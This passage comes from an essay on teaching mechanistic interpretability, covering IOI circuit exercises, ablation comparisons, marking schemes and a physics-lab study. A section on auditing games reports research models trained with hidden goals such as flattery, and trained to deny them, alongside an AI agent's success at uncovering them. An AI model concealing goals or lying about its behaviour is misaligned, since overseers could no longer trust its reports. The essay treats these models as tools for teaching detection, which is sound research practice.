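| 2. Find a circuit on four templates | 2 hours |
| 3. Test it on four held-out templates | 1 hour |
| 4. Compare four ablations and explain the disagreements | 1½ hours |
| 5. Test a rival explanation | 1½ hours |
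| 6. Compare the circuit with random sets of heads | 45 minutes |
| 7. Write a two-page report | 1¼ hours |
| 8. Attack another student's report, then answer the attack on one's own | 2 hours |

The student starts by writing a prediction in a dated file, along with the result that would make them drop it. The prediction should be one that could easily turn out to be false, such as "At most 15 heads will recover at least 70% of the score on every template." "The name movers will matter" is useless because the student has already read that they do. Nanda suggests setting a five-minute timer before testing a hypothesis and listing the ways it could be wrong. The student adds this list to the same file.

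The student uses four of Wu and colleagues' seven frames for discovery and three for testing. The test frames include the one about an argument. The student also holds out an eighth frame with a phrase inserted before the final "to", such as "John gave a drink, after some hesitation, to". Fifty prompts per frame, half in each name order, should be enough. Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, puts the standard deviation of the logit difference at around 30% of its average, so an average over 50 prompts has a standard error of about 4% of its value.

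To find the circuit, the student ablates each head in turn, using its mean over three-name prompts in the same frame, and builds a circuit of at most 15 heads. They then fix the list and run the held-out frames. These are invented results from one student:

| Template | Full model | Circuit | Recovered | Level that 95% of random sets fall below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, average of four | 3.5 | 2.9 | 83% | 9% |
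| Held out: giving, frame 5 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 79% | 8% |
| Held out: giving, frame 6 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 76% | 11% |
| Held out: argument, "said to" | 2.5 | 1.1 | 44% | 10% |
| Held out: phrase before "to" | 2.8 | 0.3 | 11% | 12% |

(The empty circuit scores zero on every frame in this example, so the percentage is simply the circuit's score divided by the full model's.)

The prediction failed. The circuit works well on ordinary giving sentences but no better than chance when a phrase comes before the final "to". Pooling the four held-out frames would hide this difference, because the combined score of 56% would suggest a circuit that is mediocre on every frame. The student now has a narrower claim that the evidence supports, and an obvious place to look for missing heads.

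### Four ablations of the same heads

Next, the student picks a few heads and measures how far the logit difference falls under each of four ablations. Every column has to name its reference prompts because, as Miller and colleagues point out, "mean ablation" is underspecified without them. These numbers are also invented:

| Head | Zero | Mean, three-name prompts | Mean, balanced two-name prompts | Resample, other name repeated | Student's explanation |
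|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Carries which name is repeated |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Mostly carries the fact that a name is repeated |
| C | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Adds something constant, perhaps on any text |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Unclear |

Head A loses twice as much under resampling because the replacement removes the right signal and inserts the wrong one. By the same reasoning, head D should have lost about 0.2, but it lost 0.9. Spare heads might explain the gap if they can make up for a missing signal but not for a misleading one. The student could test this by ablating the likely spares along with D. A student who writes "unclear" and proposes a test should get higher marks than one who gives a confident explanation of D's result.

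### An experiment that a rival could win

Suppose the student thinks that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers information about which name to avoid. A good rival explanation is that they send only the position to avoid, that of the first or the second name. The usual patch, from "John and Mary … Mary", can't separate these explanations because it changes both the name and the position, but two other patches can.

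The student runs "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and replaces the S-inhibition heads' outputs with their outputs on another prompt:

| Prompt that supplies the outputs | If the heads carry the name | If the heads carry the position |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John | John |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Mary |
| Mary and John … John | Mary | John |

Both explanations predict "John" for the usual patch, so if the answer doesn't move towards "John" there, the student has probably made a coding mistake or chosen the wrong heads. For the other two patches, the explanations make opposite predictions. Wang and colleagues found that later heads use both kinds of information and rely more on position, so the real result should fall somewhere in between, and students will have to report a mixture even if they expected a single answer.

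Someone should judge a student's experimental plan before the student runs it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses a scale for judging experiments proposed by AI agents that would work equally well for students. A plan scores 2 if it cleanly separates the hypothesis from nearby alternatives, 1 if it tests the hypothesis indirectly or leaves important alternatives open, and 0 if it doesn't test the stated hypothesis. The score doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis is right. A classmate can score a plan in ten minutes, and the student can still fix one that scores 0 before running the experiment.

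### Random heads and hostile readers

For the random comparison, the student draws 100 sets of 15 heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the circuit. The sets may include heads from the circuit, because excluding them would make the control too easy to beat.

A circuit could outperform all 100 random sets of 15 heads even if half of its own heads contribute nothing, because most sets of that size can't do the task at all once everything else is ablated. The student should also replace half of the circuit's heads with random ones from the same layers, then repeat this with different halves. If replacing some half barely lowers the score, the heads in that half probably don't belong in the circuit.

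Students then exchange reports. Each attacker gets the code as well as the text and has 90 minutes to find the most damaging reproducible result. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) provides a good starting point. It tests three published circuits, including IOI, on the inputs where the circuit's output probabilities differ most from the full model's. A student can sort all the prompts by this difference and read the worst 20.

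Any circuit will look bad on its 20 worst prompts, since the attacker chose them for that reason. For the attack to be fair, the attacker must say what these prompts have in common, write new prompts with that feature, and show that the circuit fails on those too. The explanation's author then has half an hour to concede, narrow the claim, or run one more experiment.

### Marking the tests instead of the circuit

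Students' marks should not depend on how much of the score their circuit recovers, or they will keep adjusting the test until the number rises. Here is one possible marking scheme, applied to two invented reports. In the confident report, the student claims to have explained IOI because the circuit recovers 92% of the score on the discovery templates. In the negative report, the student presents the results in the first table and concludes that the circuit doesn't generalise.

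| Criterion | Maximum | Confident report | Negative report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions are specific and came first | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Reports every held-out template separately | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Explains or tests disagreements between ablations | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Runs an experiment that the rival could have won | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Compares with random and partly random circuits | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claims no more than the evidence supports | 4 | 0 | 4 |
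| Makes a fair, reproducible attack on another report | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 7 | 23 |

A negative result also needs support, because a bug in the code can look like a failure of the circuit. To get full marks for the conclusion, the student has to show that the full model can do the task on the failed template, that the code reproduces at least one known IOI result, and that there were enough prompts to detect a difference of the size reported. With standard errors of about 4%, a fall from 83% to 11% is easy to detect, but a fall from 79% to 76% can't be distinguished from noise.

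The scheme can reward students for testing an explanation, but it can't show that the explanation is right. Specialists can't do that reliably either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists validating explanations among the field's unsolved problems.

### What teachers ask for now

Nanda's application task comes close to this kind of exercise. Applicants choose a problem, work on it for about 12 hours (20 at most) and may spend two more on a summary. He looks for a hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and a clear account of both. He says a well-analysed negative or inconclusive result is much better than a poorly supported positive one. In his guide, he recommends criticising published papers as practice and, ideally, running the experiments that would expose their flaws. The task is used to select people for a programme, so it can't show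 whether doing it improves anyone's research.

Among university courses, Northeastern University's *Week 0* most clearly states the principle that success means a rigorous investigation, "not necessarily positive results". The spring 2026 schedule (Northeastern University, 2026) sets aside time for this work, with repeated experiments in week 8, checks at larger scale or on more diverse data in week 9, and a peer review workshop in week 11.

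A separate seminar, Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026), gives 40% of the grade for presenting and criticising papers. In each session, one student leads, one highlights the paper's strengths and one has to find fault with it. This is useful practice, but a student can criticise a paper fluently without finding out whether the criticism is correct. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a graduate reading group, prefers a partial answer to a hard question over a complete answer to a trivial one.

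For the final project in Stanford's CS 221M, students recreate a key result from a published paper. The *CS 221M Final Project Description* bases the grade on whether they reproduced a key figure and whether a classmate could follow the explanation. Replication is a good way to learn methods, and a clear explanation is worth grading, but a student who found that the figure depended on one template would apparently earn nothing extra. Requiring students to change one of the paper's experimental choices and report what happens would fix much of this problem.

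### A task with no clean circuit

An exercise on a messy behaviour trains students to report a mess. In Northeastern University's *Week 8*, the class spends an hour looking for a circuit that processes puns:

1. For 15 minutes, students combine their findings from earlier weeks into a hypothesis about which layers matter.
2. For 25 minutes, they use an automatic method to rank the attention heads and compare the ranking with the hypothesis.
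3. For 20 minutes, they patch and ablate the top five heads and calculate how much of the effect those heads account for.

The class then discusses whether pun understanding has a clean, minimal circuit at all. Few exercises leave this open.

Students may use a probe for puns as the target, and if the probe has learned to recognise words that are common in jokes, the heads they find will be the ones that carry those words. Five heads is also an arbitrary number. A plot of recovery against the number of heads, with the IOI curve beside it, would show more clearly whether a small circuit exists. Students should set the standard in advance, for example that ten heads must recover 70%, because otherwise they can read any curve as fairly clean or fairly messy.

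### A plausible explanation with a planted error

Here the teacher hands out a short, well-written report with code and a convincing diagram. Its conclusion is wrong because of one planted mistake:

| Planted error | What the report claims | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The repeated name comes first in every prompt used for averaging | The duplicate token heads don't matter | Balancing the name orders |
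| Every prompt comes from one frame, with the answer always first | A head finds the name that isn't repeated | Swapping the two names |
| The patched direction relies on a part of the activation that is normally inactive | The direction carries the order of the names | Patching the whole component |
| The same prompts served to choose and to confirm the heads | All ten heads are significant | Measuring again on fresh prompts |

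If students know that every report contains an error, they will learn to object to every report. So the teacher should mix in sound reports and penalise false alarms. With three faulty reports and three sound ones, a student could gain a point for each error they locate and lose one for each sound report they reject. A student who rejected every report would then score zero at best.

Showing students a persuasive but false explanation takes the least work of these designs and is probably the best training for spotting rival explanations. It doesn't teach students to doubt their own work, which is harder. A teacher could get closer to that by planting an error in the starter code, letting students reach the wrong conclusion themselves, and telling them afterwards. Students should know at the start of the course that this may happen.

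### A model with a known circuit

In most language models nobody can mark a proposed circuit as right or wrong, because nobody knows the true one. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) get round this by training models to use a circuit chosen in advance. They start from a simple program and assign each of its steps to a component of the network. Training then pushes the network to meet three conditions:

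- it gives the right answer on ordinary inputs
- when an assigned component receives its activation from another input, the output changes just as the program's would if the same step were swapped
- when any other component receives its activation from another input, the output stays the same

The third condition is their addition. Without it, components outside the intended circuit can quietly do part of the work.

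One of the collection's 86 models performs a simplified version of IOI in three steps: it finds the repeated name's position, passes on which name to avoid, and makes the other names more likely. A teacher can score a student's circuit exactly. If the true circuit has five components and a student names six, four of them correctly, the student has found 80% of the circuit, and 67% of the components they named are correct.

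Gupta and colleagues published the answers along with the models, so students could look them up. Training a model usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card, so a teacher can make a new one for each class.

Scoring also needs care. Components outside the circuit may add a constant amount to the output, so zero ablation can make them look important when, according to the answer key, they aren't. In the IOI model, each step corresponds to a whole layer, so the key can't be used to identify which head is responsible. The known circuit holds only for inputs like those in training, so the key doesn't cover new templates.

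Students can use models designed to have a clean circuit to practise ablation and learn how often their explanations are wrong. Because the circuits are clean by design, these models are poor training for work on a messy model.

### A model with a hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, teams try to find a model's secret property. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it, some with interpretability methods and some without. According to Nanda, teams using interpretability came first and third, and a team without it came second. He calls the result a bit ambiguous, which seems right. If luck alone had decided the order of those three teams, one using interpretability would still have come first two times out of three.

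The game is especially good for teaching students not to leave out baselines. A team that spends a week on a sparse autoencoder and loses to a team that only chatted with the model will remember to try the simple method next time.

Teachers no longer have to train the models themselves. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and was also trained not to admit it. The release also includes versions of a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B, which would be easier for a class to run.

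Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools by giving them to an AI agent, which investigated each model and then made ten guesses. These are some of its success rates:

| Tools available to the agent | Found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus another model that writes varied openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a steering vector meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

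Interpretability tools helped much more with some models than with others, which the averages hide. When models were trained on documents describing the behaviour, with the simpler of two methods for preventing confessions, the tools raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference for models trained on example conversations. A teacher who picks only one kind of model could therefore convince a class that interpretability works or that it is useless. It is better to use both kinds and assign the tools to teams at random.

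Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up good evidence and still not help the agent, because the agent rarely used the tool, couldn't tell signal from noise or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Students could fail in the same ways, but they may do better or worse than the agent with the same tools, since it was a fairly small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5. To discourage lucky guessing, each team should get one guess instead of ten and state its confidence.

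### Repeating the analysis on a larger model

After completing the exercise on GPT-2 small, students should repeat it on a model that nobody has explained for them. Llama 3.1 8B is a reasonable choice. It has 1,024 attention heads, about seven times as many as GPT-2 small, and each run takes roughly 65 times as much compute. Ablating every head on the same prompts therefore takes about 460 times as much compute, so a search that took one minute on GPT-2 small would take nearly eight hours.

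| Check | What changes | What the student can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating every head | About 460 times the cost | Ablate whole layers, then the heads in the top five |
| Testing every connection | Grows faster still | Estimate the effects, then patch the largest ones |
| 100 random sets of heads | About 65 times the cost | Use 20 sets |
| Held-out templates | Names may split into several tokens | Keep only names that are one token |
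| Comparing with published heads | No published list to compare with | Run the same code on GPT-2 small first |
| The rival experiment | The prompts may no longer separate the rules | Check the predictions on the new model and write new prompts |

Searching by layer cuts 1,024 ablations to 192, but it misses a layer in which one head helps and another hurts by the same amount. Using only 20 random sets also saves computation, but a single set that matches the circuit then pushes p above 0.05.

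Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) note in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that testing each connection separately scales poorly with model size. They estimate all the effects at once using gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to each activation. On 16 of their models with known circuits, Gupta and colleagues found that the plain gradient method did poorly, but the version Hanna's team proposed, which averages gradients over several steps between the two prompts, was competitive with testing connections directly. Those models are tiny, so students should still confirm the largest effects with real patches.

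The most interesting failure is the loss of the rival experiment. The extra sentence about Mary caused GPT-2 small to make mistakes, but a better model may handle it easily. The student would then have evidence that the larger model does more than detect repeats, and would need new prompts to find out what else it does.

Students without a large graphics card can use remotely hosted models. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool in which a student patches such a model by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another's. This is a quick way to explore, but a student who needs 400 prompts and 20 random controls will still have to write code.

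### Evidence from a physics laboratory

The best evidence that such teaching can work comes from an introductory physics course. In *Teaching Critical Thinking*, Holmes, Wieman and Bonn compared about 130 students with about 130 from the previous year who had done the same experiments. Instructors told the later group to compare measurements with each other or with a model and then act on the result, usually by improving the measurements and comparing again. Students received marks for doing this. The instructors gradually removed these extra instructions, and by weeks 16 and 17 both groups received the same instructions.

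In week 2, when students had the instructions, nearly everyone in the new group proposed or made changes to their method. By the end of the course, more than half still did so without prompting, 12 times the share in the earlier group.

The results on whether students questioned a model are more relevant to interpretability. In week 17 the students' data disagreed with the formula they had. Nobody had told them to look for a disagreement, but over three-quarters of the new group noticed it, nearly four times as many as in the earlier group, and over half explained it correctly. In week 2, few students in either group had noticed a similar disagreement, and many in the new group wanted better data so that it would agree with the formula. Holmes and colleagues think that repeated work on their measurements eventually gave students enough confidence in the data to doubt the formula.

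The difference lasted among the students who took the next year's laboratory course, which had different instructors and experiments. Although the instructions now hinted that the formula might need changing, 40% of the new group gave the physical explanation, compared with 10% of the earlier group.

These differences are large and concern what students did, which matters more than what they said they valued. But the study didn't assign students to groups at random. The two classes scored similarly on physics tests, though other things may have changed between the years. The new group also learned extra tools for comparing data, so the repeated practice may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers could also see only what students wrote down.

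The trial also tested a whole teaching package over many weeks. One ten-hour IOI exercise is a much smaller intervention, so it would be unreasonable to expect the same effect. The physics result supports a course in which students repeatedly test and revise their explanations on several problems, with gradually less instruction.

There is much less evidence from machine learning. Lincroft and colleagues compared their patching tool with a popular interactive guide to transformers in a study of 61 non-experts, but the results of a knowledge test were inconclusive. Of the 32 people using the patching tool, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with one of the 29 using the guide. This shows that the tool encourages people to experiment, but the study didn't measure whether they learned to doubt a result. Northeastern invited students on its spring 2026 course to join a study of what they learned,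 which could eventually provide more evidence. Instructors could also test this teaching in replication projects like Stanford's by recording which checks students ran before and after it.

### Objections

The most serious worry is that beginners already have too much to learn. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, none with a machine learning research background. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in a model, but they struggled to design experiments that would test whether it generalized. One student generated more prompt variants than they could read. A beginner given eight templates and four ablations might well have the same trouble.

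This is a good reason to supply the code and a results table and to introduce the steps one at a time, but not to leave the checks until later. The workshop students found it hard to design the experiment, and more practice with single prompts wouldn't have taught them how.

Some students will also be discouraged when their first circuit fails on a held-out template. Nanda says some rejected applicants enjoyed his 12-hour task so much that they decided to pursue research. But applicants to research programmes aren't typical students, and he might not hear from those the task put off. Letting students complete the ordinary notebook first gives them an early success. A marking scheme that gives a failed circuit 23 out of 25 should also help.

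Students could start doing the checks by rote, for example running 100 random sets of heads because the form has a box for them, without thinking about what the result means. The physics trial suggests that this happens to some extent, since nearly everyone improved their method when told to, but a little under half stopped once they no longer had the instructions. A fixed checklist makes this worse. In later exercises, the teacher should ask only how the claim could be wrong, and give marks for choosing the one or two checks that matter and explaining why the others don't.

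Nanda's advice to spend at most a month on the basics is harder to answer, because better exercises take time away from research. The redesigned exercise takes about 7% of a 160-hour month, which seems reasonable if it replaces a second or third guided notebook. The other designs fit better into the weeks that follow, when he recommends throwaway projects of one to five days. An exercise with a planted error takes an afternoon, and an auditing game takes a few days. Students who already have a good mentor and a real research question can probably skip most of these exercises, as long as someone challenges their results as hard as a classmate would.
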